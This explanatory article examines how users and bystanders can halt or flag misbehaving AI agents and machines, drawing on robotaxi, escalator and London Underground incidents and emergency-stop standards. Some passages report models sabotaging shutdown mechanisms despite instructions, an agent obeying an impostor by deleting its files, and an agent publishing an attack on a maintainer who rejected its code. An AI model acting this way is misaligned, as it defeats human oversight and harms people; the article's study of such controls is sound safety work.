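# Letting users and bystanders halt or flag a misbehaving AI agent

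## What it means to halt or flag an AI system

Halt and flag controls let people stop a misbehaving AI agent, or raise an alarm about it, without relying on the agent to detect its own mistake. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out many-step tasks with little supervision. Some agents work through software, such as an assistant that manages a person's email, and others through a machine, such as a driverless taxi. The first person to see an agent fail may be a customer or a stranger on the sidewalk, who may have no way to stop it.

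That happened in San Francisco on October 27, 2025. Kit Kat, a shop cat, walked under a driverless taxi that was waiting for passengers. Meg Brigman crouched at the front of the car and tried to lure him out. Once she had moved out of its path, the car pulled away and a rear tire hit the cat, who died soon after. Waymo, the company that runs the taxis, lets passengers reach a human by tapping a button on the car's screen or in its app. The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) reported that the only official remedy for a person outside the car was to scan a QR code on the bodywork, which led to a webpage with contact information. Security footage showed the cat under the car for about 25 seconds before the car drove off, according to Mission Local (2025). That is very little time to scan a code, find a number and explain the problem.

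### Users, bystanders and operators

Brigman was a bystander, meaning someone who did not choose to use an AI system but is affected by it or close enough to see it fail. A user, such as a passenger or an account holder, has chosen to use the system. The operator is the company or person that runs it day to day, and may not be the developer that built it.

Software agents can also affect bystanders, who may never see the agent itself. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib, turned down code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then apparently wrote and published an article accusing him of selfishness. In his account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh said the agent's owner was unknown. When The Decoder published *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, the agent was still running on the code-hosting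 site GitHub and nobody had claimed responsibility for it. Shambaugh could see the harm but did not know whom to tell.

A person in that position might want to halt the system, which means making it stop acting, or to flag a failure, which means reporting it to someone who can act on it while the system keeps running. The QR code on the Waymo and the passengers' support button were both ways to flag, since each led to a person who would then have to decide what to do. Halting and flagging exist alongside self-monitoring, the checks that the AI system makes on itself or that the operator makes with its own sensors, software and staff. Waymo's self-monitoring had a gap in this case because the cars have no sensors underneath. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told The New York Times that the cars can recognize a police officer's hand signals, but that this one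 probably could not infer that a woman peering under it might mean there was a problem.

### Stop requests and hard stops

One way to halt an AI system is to send it a stop request, for example by typing "stop" to a chatbot. The request works only if the system reads and obeys it. A hard stop works without the system's cooperation, for instance by ending its process or cutting its access to an account.

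In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) distinguishes an agent's model from the program that runs it. When asked to send an email, the model only produces text requesting that the email be sent. An ordinary program, which holds the password to the email account, reads that text and sends the email. A typed "stop" goes to the model, where it is one of many inputs that affect its output. Revoking the password prevents the program from sending the email, whatever text the model produces.

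Experiments suggest that models sometimes decide not to comply with a stop request. Schlatter and colleagues, whose work Perez reviews, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when the researchers had explicitly told them to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, which takes priority over anything a user types, made most models more likely to resist. These tests were artificial, and a benchmark of more realistic and harmless situations put resistance to shutdown at roughly 16%. The opposite failure is an agent that obeys stop requests from anyone, including impostors. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's.

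Hard stops avoid the first of these problems, but they need access that outsiders seldom have. An account holder can revoke a password, for example, but Shambaugh could not have revoked anything. Even users may be unable to intervene. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026), which documents the safety features of agents on the market, grades agents on a five-level scale of autonomy. At the lowest level, the user operates the system and the agent helps on demand. At the fourth, the agent contacts the user only when it gets stuck, and at the fifth, the user can watch but cannot get involved. The index records stop and abort controls separately and treats them as most relevant for agents that run continuously or start on a trigger, possibly with nobody watching.

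### How an emergency stop works

Engineers settled most of the principles of a hard stop for factory machines long before AI agents existed. The main standard is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), from the International Organization for Standardization. It requires that a single human action trigger the emergency stop, and that the stop be available at all times and override every other function in every mode of operation. The stop must leave other protective functions intact, such as those that free trapped people or put out fires. The machine must then stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset itself must not restart the machine.

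ISO requires an emergency stop to be designed so that the person pressing the button need not consider the consequences, which matters especially for people without training. The designer has to consider them beforehand. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a roller should not have to wonder whether stopping the roller will damage the motor. Under the standard, an emergency stop may complement other safeguards but must not replace them.

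Typing "stop" to an AI agent meets almost none of these requirements. The agent may follow its other instructions instead, and nothing outside the model keeps the agent stopped until a person resets it.

A machine can stop in more than one way. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into numbered categories, which Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains for a robot arm:

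- In a category 0 stop, the power goes off immediately. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may swing away from its planned path.
- In a category 1 stop, the power stays on while the arm slows down along its planned path, and goes off once the arm is still.
- In a category 2 stop, the arm also slows under control, but the power stays available afterwards.

For emergency stops ISO lists only categories 0 and 1, and leaves the choice to an assessment of the risks.

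### When stopping is dangerous

Stops come in different categories because cutting the power can do harm. A safe state is one in which a stopped system does no further harm, and for many machines, being off is not a safe state. A robot arm bolted to the floor generally comes to rest safely without power, but a walking humanoid robot falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was supposed to protect, as Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out. ISO is now drafting separate rules, titled *Robotics*, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced.

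Chemical plants have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Perez explains that the running process controls heat, pressure and reactive material, so an abrupt halt can cause the release operators were trying to prevent. Staff must shut the plant down in a set order.

A Canadian rail disaster shows how a reasonable halt can go wrong when the people carrying it out cannot see what it will disable. On July 5, 2013, a crew parked a freight train loaded with crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes supplied by the lead locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway instructed. With no engine running, the air pressure leaked away, and shortly before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed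 in the center of the town and killed forty-seven people.

A halted agent leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent. Perez argues that a clean stop has to deal with each of these.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone should be able to press the button without thinking about the effects. One solution is to build the safe sequence into the stop, so that a single press starts an orderly shutdown. The European Union's Machinery Regulation tends toward this approach. It requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it lets the remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine order it to a safe position as well as stop it. The regulation does not require an emergency stop on machines where one would not lessen the risk. The other solution is to let many people flag a problem but only a few halt the system.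 California adopted this arrangement for oil refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant. There, any refinery employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

### Perez's four questions

Whether a stop works therefore depends on more than the button. Perez, who also studied some 1,400 incidents of AI harm and forty AI governance instruments, divides the problem into four questions: what people can stop and at what risk, who may stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts in that decision. The table gives slightly simplified versions of Perez's answers for a chemical plant and for AI agents.

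| Question | Chemical plant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | The whole process, but only in stages; an abrupt stop is itself a hazard | Parts of the system; halting one may leave others running, and the agent may work around the halt |
| Who may stop it? | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Developer, operator and infrastructure provider can each stop a part, and none can stop the whole |
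| On what evidence? | Readings that cross thresholds set in advance | Largely the company's own judgment, on evidence that the system can corrupt |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Certified experts and officials | Developer, operator and user each know a part, and the law gives no means of combining their accounts |

The same questions help explain what went wrong for Kit Kat. The car could stop, and it stayed still while Brigman was in its path, but she had no authority over it and no control to press. Anyone who bent down could see the evidence, but the car's sensors could not detect it. The car responded to Brigman only as an obstacle, so what she knew did not affect it. Waymo's initial statement also left her out, saying only that a cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away." Mission Local reported that the company later said it had omitted her to avoid suggesting that she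 was to blame.

### Why most alarms can be false

Giving outsiders a button has a drawback that simple arithmetic can show. The figures here are illustrative and do not come from a real taxi service.

Suppose passengers take a million rides and the car fails in 100 of them. Passengers press the emergency button in 60 of those 100 rides. They also press it in 0.1% of the other 999,900 rides, by mistake, out of nerves or as a prank, which adds about 1,000 presses. The operator receives about 1,060 presses, of which 60 (under 6%) are justified. The rest are false alarms, meaning halts or flags made when nothing was wrong.

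The passengers in this example are careful, and 999 out of every 1,000 leave the button alone when nothing is wrong. Most presses are still false alarms because failures are so rare. If passengers pressed the button in all 100 failures, the share of justified presses would rise only to about 9%. For half of the presses to be justified, with 60 real failures flagged, false alarms would have to fall to about one in 16,700 rides.

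Still, a press raises the chance that a ride is failing from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 18, which is high enough to be well worth checking. How much the operator should do in response depends on how disruptive a false alarm would be. If every press stopped the car in traffic, the service would make about 17 needless stops for each justified one. If every press opened a voice line to a trained person, the operator would have to answer one call in roughly every 940 rides, which seems manageable.

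The danger for people who receive alarms or questions is an alert flood, when more arrive than they can handle properly. A milder version of the problem is familiarity, when people attribute an alarm to an everyday cause. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms warned the control room of high pressure in the equipment. Staff blamed a common, long-standing problem with condensate in the pipes. The real cause was methyl mercaptan, and its release killed four workers, as Perez recounts.

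### What outsiders add to self-monitoring

To illustrate the benefit, suppose that self-monitoring misses 5% of an agent's failures, and that users and bystanders catch 40% of those (the added detection). Out of 1,000 failures, self-monitoring catches 950, users and bystanders catch 20 of the remaining 50, and 30 go undetected. The undetected share therefore falls from 5% to 3%.

The outsiders' overall catch rate is not part of this sum, and it can be misleading. Suppose an AI system has 1,000 failures and self-monitoring misses 50 of them. One group of outsiders reports 600 failures, but only 5 of the 50 that self-monitoring missed. Another group reports just 100, including 20 of the missed ones. The first group reports six times as many failures, yet it leaves 45 unnoticed while the second leaves 30. The first group's other 595 reports cover failures that the operator's own checks would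 have caught anyway. Those reports can help if they arrive sooner, but they do not reduce the number of failures that nobody notices.

Outsiders and self-monitoring often miss the same failures. If their misses were independent, the two catch rates would be the same and the distinction would not matter. Fog that hides a pedestrian from a car's cameras may also hide the pedestrian from the passenger. A user who follows a software agent only through its own progress messages will miss whatever those messages omit, and so will monitoring software that reads the same messages. Outsiders add most when they have a different view or know something the operator does not, as Brigman did when she looked under the car.

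Added detection is also hard to measure, because some of the failures that self-monitoring missed were never reported by anyone. An operator can count the reports of failures it didn't already know about, but it needs another source, such as a later audit or footage from someone else's camera, to find the failures that everyone overlooked.

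## Emergency stops for the public on escalators and trains

The emergency stop on a station escalator is one of the simplest hard stops. Anyone can stop the steps by pressing the red button at the top or bottom, without training or permission, but the button only helps if someone nearby presses it.

Shortly before 5 a.m. on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey, 40, lost his footing near the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in the Boston suburb of Somerville. The machinery caught his clothing, which wrapped around his neck, and he died ten days later. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* describes surveillance footage of more than a dozen commuters walking past as he tried to free himself. One man seems to watch for a moment before turning away. The escalator kept running until about 5:21, according to Particle.news' *Video Shows More Than 20-Minute Delay Before Escalator Was Stopped*.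 It stopped when an employee of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs the station, pressed the stop button.

The footage does not show whether the commuters were unaware of the button or did not think they were seeing an emergency. The MBTA addressed the first possibility after the footage came out in mid-May. It began running an announcement on station screens showing riders where the buttons were and advising them to press one and call 911 in an emergency, according to Particle.news' *MBTA Rolls Out Escalator Safety PSAs After Davis Square Death*.

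In June, an escalator in neighboring Cambridge caught someone's loose clothing. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) reported that passers-by stopped it and that firefighters and MBTA staff freed the person unhurt. On July 31, the escalator that had trapped McCluskey caught a woman's clothing. WHDH (2026) reported that the rider ahead of her pressed the button and that the woman's hand was injured. An MBTA spokesperson praised the rider and said that "any member of the public can stop an escalator", Elevator World (2026) reported.

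Two rescues cannot prove that the campaign worked. McCluskey's death had been in the news for weeks, so riders may have learned about the buttons from the coverage. The July rescuer was also on the same escalator, a few steps from the woman who fell. And there is no count of how often riders pressed the button in earlier accidents, so the two rescues cannot be compared with a baseline.

### What the escalator's own sensors miss

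Escalators can also stop themselves. The comb-like plates at each end can detect a trapped shoe and shut the machine down, according to LA Metro (2008), the Los Angeles transit agency. Hill's *Woman Falls Down Subway Escalator* reported that an escalator at Harvard station, also near Boston, stopped by itself after a woman had a seizure and fell, and her clothes jammed it. At Davis in February, however, the steps kept moving for more than 20 minutes with a man's clothing caught in the machinery.

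Operators also rely on staff to monitor escalators, and staff can respond quickly when they are nearby. At Rhode Island Avenue station in Washington, a person with a pushcart fell backwards on a rising escalator, and the station manager shut it down about 57 seconds later, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026). At Davis, the MBTA took more than 22 minutes to make contact with McCluskey, as Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reported. For most of that time, passing commuters were the only people in a position to help. They saw a failure that the sensors and staff had missed, but none of them stopped the escalator.

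One objection to a stop button that anyone can press is that some people will press it for fun. Security cameras recorded children shutting down every escalator in a Los Angeles station, and LA Metro's repair staff had to spend time and money restarting them. This was partly because of a safety feature that keeps a machine stopped until someone deliberately resets it. The feature prevents the machine from starting up again under a trapped person, but it also means that someone has to reset the machine after a prank.

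Washington's transit authority, WMATA, discourages pranks without hiding the emergency stop buttons on its escalators. WMATA's *Elevators and Escalators* tells riders to press one in an emergency. An archived version of the page adds that pressing a button sets off an alarm, and that signs on the escalator explain the buttons and warn against misuse. The alarm is equally likely to draw attention to a person who needs help and to a child who pressed the button as a joke.

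There is a strong case for letting any member of the public press an escalator's emergency stop button, because failing to stop it when necessary can kill someone, while a needless stop means riders have to walk until someone restarts it.

### Why a train does not always stop

Unlike an escalator, a stopped train may be in a tunnel, so railways have had to work out what passengers should be able to do about an emergency that the driver cannot see.

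In Britain, the Regulation of Railways Act 1868 required companies to give passengers on long non-stop journeys a way to communicate with the crew. Passengers who used it without good cause could be fined. Later trains had a chain or handle that applied the brakes, so passengers could halt the train as well as flag a problem.

A passenger who pulls a brake handle knows what is happening in the carriage but often not where the train is. Someone who sees smoke may stop the train on a bridge or deep in a tunnel, where firefighters and ambulances will struggle to reach it. Modern alarms are designed to combine the passenger's knowledge of the carriage with the driver's knowledge of the line. Under EN 16334, the European standard for passenger alarms, the alarm applies the brakes when the train is at a platform, but between stations the driver can continue to a safer place.

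London Underground's trains follow a similar rule. If any part of the train is at a platform, pulling the alarm handle automatically applies the emergency brake. Anywhere else, the alarm alerts the driver and the train continues to the next station. The principle is that a station is the best place to deal with an emergency, according to *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), a report by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB).

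For the same reason, passengers on the Underground cannot open the doors in an emergency. In a tunnel, they could step into the gap between the train and the wall and touch an electrified rail. London Underground tries to keep people on board because they are almost always safer there. The last death in a train fire on the network was in 1958.

After someone pulls the handle, the alarm becomes a conversation. On the type of train involved at Holland Park, it works like this:

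1. A loud alarm sounds in the cab, and a display shows which car it came from.
2. The driver presses a button to acknowledge it. The sound drops to about half its volume, and a sign reading "driver aware" lights up below the handle.
3. The driver presses a second button and picks up a handset. This turns on every loudspeaker and microphone in that car, so that anyone there can answer.

Most alarms are for everyday emergencies, such as a passenger falling ill or the doors closing between a parent and a child. Individual drivers rarely deal with one; the driver at Holland Park had dealt with five in a little over four years.

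Passengers can also pull the handle as a prank, and a single prank can delay many people. Letting a train continue to the next station when someone pulls the handle between stations limits the harm, because a prankster then cannot strand passengers in a tunnel.

### Two trains that stopped with their doors shut

The rule is awkward to apply when a train is just leaving a station. The alarm stops the train because part of it is still at the platform, but the front may already be in the tunnel, so the driver cannot simply open all the doors. This happened at Holland Park in August 2013 and again at Clapham Common in May 2023, when smoke entered the train. The table draws on RAIB's report on Holland Park and its *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024).

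| | Holland Park, 2013 | Clapham Common, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the smoke | Almost certainly a faulty motor | Probably debris heating up on part of the braking system |
| Part of the train in the tunnel | Some of the first car, out of eight | The first two cars, out of six |
| First passengers climb out | About 1 minute 40 seconds after the stop | About 2 minutes 23 seconds after the stop |
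| Staff open the first doors | After about 3 minutes | After about 4 minutes 38 seconds |
| Passengers who climbed out | About 13 | About 100, of an estimated 500 on board |

In both cases the halt worked within seconds, and there was no fire. What failed was everything that should have followed the halt.

At Holland Park, staff at the previous station had already reported a burning smell to the control room. The controllers had 73 seconds to tell the driver to wait at Holland Park with the doors open, but they did not, possibly because one controller was taking over from another. The train's software was not sensitive enough to detect the motor fault. A passenger stopped the train instead, about five meters after it had set off.

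The driver asked over the intercom what was wrong. Passengers reportedly shouted "there's a fire", but he heard "there's a fight". The platform camera showed someone pulling hard at the doors, and he thought this person was trying to join the fight. If there had been a fight, keeping the doors shut would have been sensible.

Meanwhile, passengers were pulling more handles, and the alarm sounded seven times in almost three minutes. Seven alarms from different parts of a train are strong evidence of a serious problem, but the driver did not know there were seven. Each new alarm sounded the same as the first, and he believed that a single alarm kept timing out and restarting. The list of cars was on a screen on the other side of the cab. Pressing the intercom button again would have cut off the first car and connected him to the latest one without showing which car it was. His training had covered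 only single alarms. Even seven alarms, very few for an alert flood, were more than one person could make sense of while also talking to passengers and calling the control room.

He then walked back through the train to investigate and left his radio behind. The controllers could see people climbing out between the cars on camera, but they could not contact him. Passengers in the rest of the train had heard nothing from him since the stop, and one feared that something had happened to him.

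RAIB recommended a review of the alarm's design. London Underground carried one out and proposed no further action, according to RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status*.

### The same failure ten years later

The driver at Clapham Common roughly understood the passengers' reports of smoke and a burning smell, and concluded that the cause was "brake dust", the staff's name for a harmless and very common problem. Passengers reported smoke or burning smells to station staff every week. As at DuPont's plant in La Porte, a familiar explanation made an alarm seem routine. This time the explanation was more or less correct, but the passengers couldn't have known that.

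The driver kept trying to call the controller, who was busy with another incident, instead of making an announcement. The passengers got no information for about four and a half minutes. London Underground's rule book required drivers to tell passengers what had happened, but it listed telling the controller first and had no instructions for what to do if the controller did not answer.

Staff could have opened the doors much sooner. The driver could not open the doors at the platform without also opening those in the tunnel, but staff on the platform could open individual doors from outside with a valve. A station assistant arrived and wanted to do this. The rules allowed it in an emergency without anyone's permission, but the assistant apparently did not know that, because in training and in practice staff had always asked first. The assistant radioed the station manager repeatedly and heard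 no reply. The manager was upstairs closing the station gates, as the evacuation plan required, and noise probably drowned out the messages.

Passengers on the platform then set off two fire alarms, which triggered a recorded message telling everyone to leave the station. Hundreds of people were still behind locked doors. Someone on the platform broke a window with a tool, and passengers began to climb out through it.

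Only a few people reported minor injuries, partly through luck. The platform is 3.7 meters wide and has a track on each side. A southbound train had pulled in on the other side 23 seconds after the first one stopped, so nobody could fall onto that track. The halt also left another train farther back on the line without power for about forty minutes, with 500 to 600 people on board.

RAIB explains the passengers' reaction as a decision based on the information they had, not simply as panic. When the car has smoke in it, the doors are locked and a platform is just outside, breaking a window can look like the rational choice. Fear also spreads through a crowd until someone with authority explains what is happening. London Underground staff told RAIB that smoke from trains seldom provokes such a reaction, and passengers stayed calm when another train produced heavier smoke at South Kensington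 station in November 2013. Andrew Hall, the chief inspector, said in a statement from RAIB (2024) that passengers who received neither information nor visible help turned to "desperate measures".

Replying to people who use an emergency stop is therefore as important as giving them the stop. The passengers could halt the train, but they could not open its doors or find out whether anyone was dealing with the smoke. It would have taken almost no effort to announce that the driver knew about the smoke and that staff were coming.

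London Underground had learned much of this after Holland Park but did not retain it. In 2015 it told the rail regulator that it would have staff act out the Holland Park incident in training. In 2016 it cut drivers' annual refresher course from four days to one and dropped the exercise. Neither the Clapham Common driver, who trained in 2019, nor the station assistant had ever heard of Holland Park.

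The company's risk model was also incomplete, because it counted the danger of passengers escaping from a train only when a fire was confirmed, which is very rare. It would have excluded the incidents at both Holland Park and Clapham Common. An operator that treats unconfirmed alarms as harmless will underestimate the risk, because people who believe they are in danger may hurt themselves trying to get away.

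RAIB made three recommendations after passengers climbed out through the windows of a train at Clapham Common. By April 2025, the regulator had closed the one about retaining lessons from earlier incidents, according to Stewart (2025), in *RAIB Report*. The other two, on staff procedures and training and on risk assessment, were still open almost two years after the incident.

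## What passengers can do to stop a driverless taxi

Passengers in a driverless taxi can press a button to request a stop or call the company's support staff, and in some cars they can open a door by hand. The driving software usually determines where the car stops, whereas on the London Underground the driver decides where to stop when a passenger pulls the alarm handle between stations. None of the controls in the taxi companies' rider guides clearly stops a moving car without relying on the driving software.

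### What each control does

To end a Waymo ride early, a passenger taps "Pull over" in the app or on the car's screen. The car then finds a safe place to stop, unless the passenger cancels the request, according to Waymo's *In-car features*. Support may call into the car to check that everything is all right. On the screen, the option is under the cabin preferences, with settings such as temperature and music.

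Passengers can also call Support. Waymo tells passengers who feel threatened to call 911, and calling through the app also alerts Support. The cars still have steering wheels and pedals, which passengers are not supposed to touch. A reporter who rode in one in Austin wrote in PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber* that the ride stops if anyone touches the wheel or tries to sit in the driver's seat. That might serve as a crude emergency stop, but Waymo does not offer it as one.

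Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs purpose-built cars with no steering wheel. Zoox's *Rider Manual* describes a stop that involves a member of staff:

1. The passenger taps "Pull Over" on the touchscreen.
2. Zoox Support speaks to the passengers through the car's audio system to confirm the request.
3. The car pulls over when conditions are safe, which may not be immediately.
4. Support helps to open the doors.

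An Emergency Call Button above each row of seats also connects passengers to Support, possibly after a brief delay. The button does not call 911, but Support can request that the car pull over, contact the emergency services, or do both. The car also has two emergency door handles, which Zoox tells passengers to use only if Support instructs them to get out immediately or if they cannot reach Support. The manual does not present the handles as a way to stop a moving car.

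Tesla's newest robotaxi, the Cybercab, has no steering wheel or pedals. Passengers can ask it to pull over through the touchscreen, the app or a physical Stop button between the ceiling lights, which also connects them to Support. The car then stops at the side of the road as soon as it safely can, which may take longer on a highway.

Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) says that if the car does not respond, or the passenger is in imminent danger, the passenger can pull the door lever all the way up to release the door mechanically. Once the door opens, the Cybercab ends the trip and stops in its lane as soon as it safely can. At highway speed it may pull over instead.

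The door release is the closest any of the three companies comes to giving passengers a hard stop, and it works even if the car has lost power. But the car apparently still controls the braking, since it may pull over instead of stopping in its lane. The passenger also has to open the door of a moving car to trigger the stop.

When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in 2025, an employee rode along as a safety monitor. The monitor had a "Stop in Lane" button, while passengers had only "Pull Over" and "Support", according to Not Tesla App's *First Look at Tesla's Robotaxi App and Its Features*. Teslarati reported that on one ride in Austin, the monitor pressed the button when the car seemed unable to handle a UPS truck parking in front of it. Tesla began offering rides without monitors to the public in January 2026. Tesla North's *Don’t Touch the Wheel* (2026) describes a video of one of these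 rides, in which a passenger tugged on the steering wheel and got a warning not to touch it, but no control of the car.

Baidu, the Chinese technology company that runs the Apollo Go robotaxis, gives passengers an SOS button and shows a support number on the rear-seat screen. Passengers have also been able to open the doors of a stopped car themselves.

The table sorts these controls by whether they depend on the car's software and on a network connection.

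| Control | Type | Does it work without a connection? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo: Pull over | Stop request | Not from the app if the phone is offline; unclear for the car's screen |
| Zoox: Pull Over | Stop request, which staff confirm | Apparently not, because staff have to speak to the passengers |
| Tesla: Pull Over or Stop button | Stop request | Not from the app if the phone is offline; unclear for the controls in the car |
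| Tesla Cybercab: door lever | Mechanical door release, which prompts the car to stop | Yes for the door; unclear for the braking |
| Zoox: emergency door handle | Way out of the car | Yes |
| Support, SOS and emergency calls | Flag | No |

The unclear entries matter because a car may lose its connection in the same incident that makes a passenger want to get out. A dashboard button that looks wired to the brakes may instead send a message to a distant server.

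### The 2019 plan for an emergency stop

The industry considered most of these issues before driverless taxis were common. In 2019, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, an industry group, published *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors*, a short paper on how such a control should work. The paper recommended that every commercial driverless taxi have an emergency stop that passengers can reach easily and use at any time.

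When a passenger uses the stop control, the car should first look for a place to stop immediately outside the flow of traffic. If there is none, it should come to a controlled stop in its own lane. It could then turn on its hazard lights and stay put until someone with authority, such as the fleet operator, lets it continue. The consortium also wanted the car to be able to stay still without relying on its power supply, and suggested warning passengers about vehicles passing nearby.

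When a passenger asks the car to stop, it should respond at once, for example by slowing down or announcing that it is about to stop. Otherwise the passenger cannot tell whether the request has gone through.

To discourage needless use of the control, the consortium suggested warning labels, careful placement or a control that takes two motions to operate. It distinguished misuse, where passengers misunderstand the system, from abuse, where they deliberately defeat its safety measures. A label can help with misuse but is unlikely to deter someone who wants to stop a taxi for fun. For abuse, the consortium raised the possibility of policies like those for emergency stops on trains.

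A control that is hard to press by accident can also be hard to press in an emergency. Two motions may be too many for someone who is having a stroke or has limited use of their hands. The consortium told developers to consider passengers who might be unable to operate the control. This matters more when there is no driver to help. According to research for the UK government, a taxi driver may reassure older passengers, help them physically or speak clearly to someone with a sensory impairment.

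The consortium left open whether a passenger should be able to cancel a stop. Someone who hits the button by mistake on a highway could prevent a dangerous halt by canceling it. But the emergencies the consortium considered included violence between passengers, and an attacker could cancel the victim's request. Waymo lets passengers cancel an ordinary request to pull over, where the stakes are lower. For an emergency stop, it might be safer to let the passenger ask for a cancellation and have a staff member look inside the car before agreeing.

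A year later, another industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, published *AVSC Best Practice for Passenger-Initiated Emergency Trip Interruption* (2020). Its recommendations were weaker in one respect, because they called for an emergency stop, an emergency call or both. A company could therefore follow them without giving passengers any way to stop the car directly. The group acknowledged that the industry had not agreed on how much control passengers should have.

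It also wanted emergency controls to look noticeably different from those for ordinary changes to a trip, according to ANSI (2020), the American standards body. The Cybercab's Stop button is separate from its touchscreen, but Tesla's instructions for it are confusing, and a frightened passenger is unlikely to have read them. Tesla tells passengers in one place to use the button only in emergencies, but elsewhere lists it among the ways to end a ride when the situation is not immediately dangerous.

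### Who should decide where the car stops

Operators have good reason not to let passengers stop the car instantly. A passenger in the back seat may not see a truck approaching from behind, which the car's sensors can probably detect. Passengers may also mistake a safe maneuver for a dangerous one.

A driverless taxi can stop without braking violently. Under the European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, a car stopping to minimize risk should normally aim to brake no harder than 4 meters per second squared. At that rate, a car traveling at 30 meters per second (67 miles per hour) stops in 7.5 seconds, over about 113 meters. The greater danger comes afterwards, when the car is standing in a lane where other drivers do not expect it. If the car could reach the shoulder in another 20 seconds, waiting to stop there would usually be safer.

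Operators accept stops in traffic when their own systems initiate them. A Waymo may stop in the road if its software determines that this is the safest option. After detecting a collision, a Tesla robotaxi stops in its lane, turns on its hazard lights and connects passengers to staff, according to Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi*. The disagreement is therefore mainly about who should be allowed to order a stop in traffic.

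Passengers have the strongest case for stopping the taxi themselves when the driving software is the problem. When a passenger asks the taxi to pull over, the software has to choose a safe place and drive there. If it has lost track of where it is or cannot plan a route, it may handle that request badly too, so the passenger needs a control that bypasses it.

The industry designed its recommendations largely for emergencies other than bad driving by the car. The 2019 paper gave as examples a fire in the cabin, a violent passenger, an earthquake and a collapsing bridge. Edward Straub, who directed the group behind the 2020 recommendations, wrote in WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that the cars would be able to handle driving and internal system problems themselves. He said passengers might need to interrupt a trip for reasons "completely unrelated"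 to the driving, and compared the controls to the stop and call buttons in an elevator.

If a passenger has a heart attack and the software is working properly, a stop request is better than a hard stop, because the car can find somewhere an ambulance can reach. If the software is failing, the request may do nothing. A passenger should therefore have both controls, with the hard stop as the fallback. A separate, simple controller could perform the hard stop by turning on the hazard lights and slowing the car along its current path without locking the wheels, much like a category 1 stop on a robot arm. This would still be riskier than a good stop at the roadside, and the car would need some way to stay in its lane on a bend.

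Stopping can also be the wrong response. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* reports that people outside the car have harassed and threatened Waymo passengers. Those passengers needed the car to drive away. Waymo pointed out that they could call 911, speak to Support or change their destination, but a new destination does not help if someone is standing in front of the car.

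### The Waymo that kept circling

In January 2025, news outlets reported that a Waymo had driven a passenger, Mike Johns, in circles around a parking lot. According to Smiley's *Going in circles*, the button to stop the ride seemingly did not work, and Johns had to contact support for help stopping the car.

The elevator comparison leaves out this kind of failure. The driving had gone wrong in a way that any passenger would notice within a minute or two, though there was no fire or illness in the car. The control that should have ended the ride apparently failed as well. Johns got help because the line to Support was still working.

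It is not clear why the button failed. Smiley, a former corporate director of AI, says a poor internet connection could make the button in the app fail but should not affect the buttons in the car. Smiley argues that passengers need an offline way to stop the car and get out, and calls buttons that depend on the internet a serious design flaw.

Smiley also suspects a gap in Waymo's monitoring, since software could easily detect a car that keeps driving in circles. But the account does not establish whether Waymo had already noticed the problem when Johns called. If it had, his call did not improve detection. Either way, he needed a person to get the car to stop.

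### The mass stall in Wuhan

On the evening of March 31, 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, without pulling over. Police attributed this to a "system malfunction" and said nobody was injured, according to an Associated Press report in Courthouse News. Some cars stopped in the fast lane of an expressway with traffic passing on both sides, as Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026) described, and there were some collisions.

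Passengers who called for help had mixed results:

- One passenger's screen promised that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button and was told that staff were on their way. The passenger eventually opened the door and left, according to The Republic.
- A man surnamed Lu spent nearly two hours in a car on the city's Third Ring Road as trucks sped past. He called the SOS system useless. A video he provided showed that calls to the number on the screen cut off automatically, City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reported. He eventually got through on a separate hotline.
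- A passenger stuck on an overpass for more than 90 minutes reached several agents, who all said they had sent a specialist. After 10:30 p.m. the passenger's order was canceled, according to Information Age's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* (2026). The passenger was still in the car.

Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026) reported that another passenger needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service. Staff did answer some calls, but reaching them did not necessarily bring help. These accounts come from people who posted online or spoke to reporters, and passengers who got help quickly had less reason to do either, so the accounts cannot show what share of calls Baidu answered.

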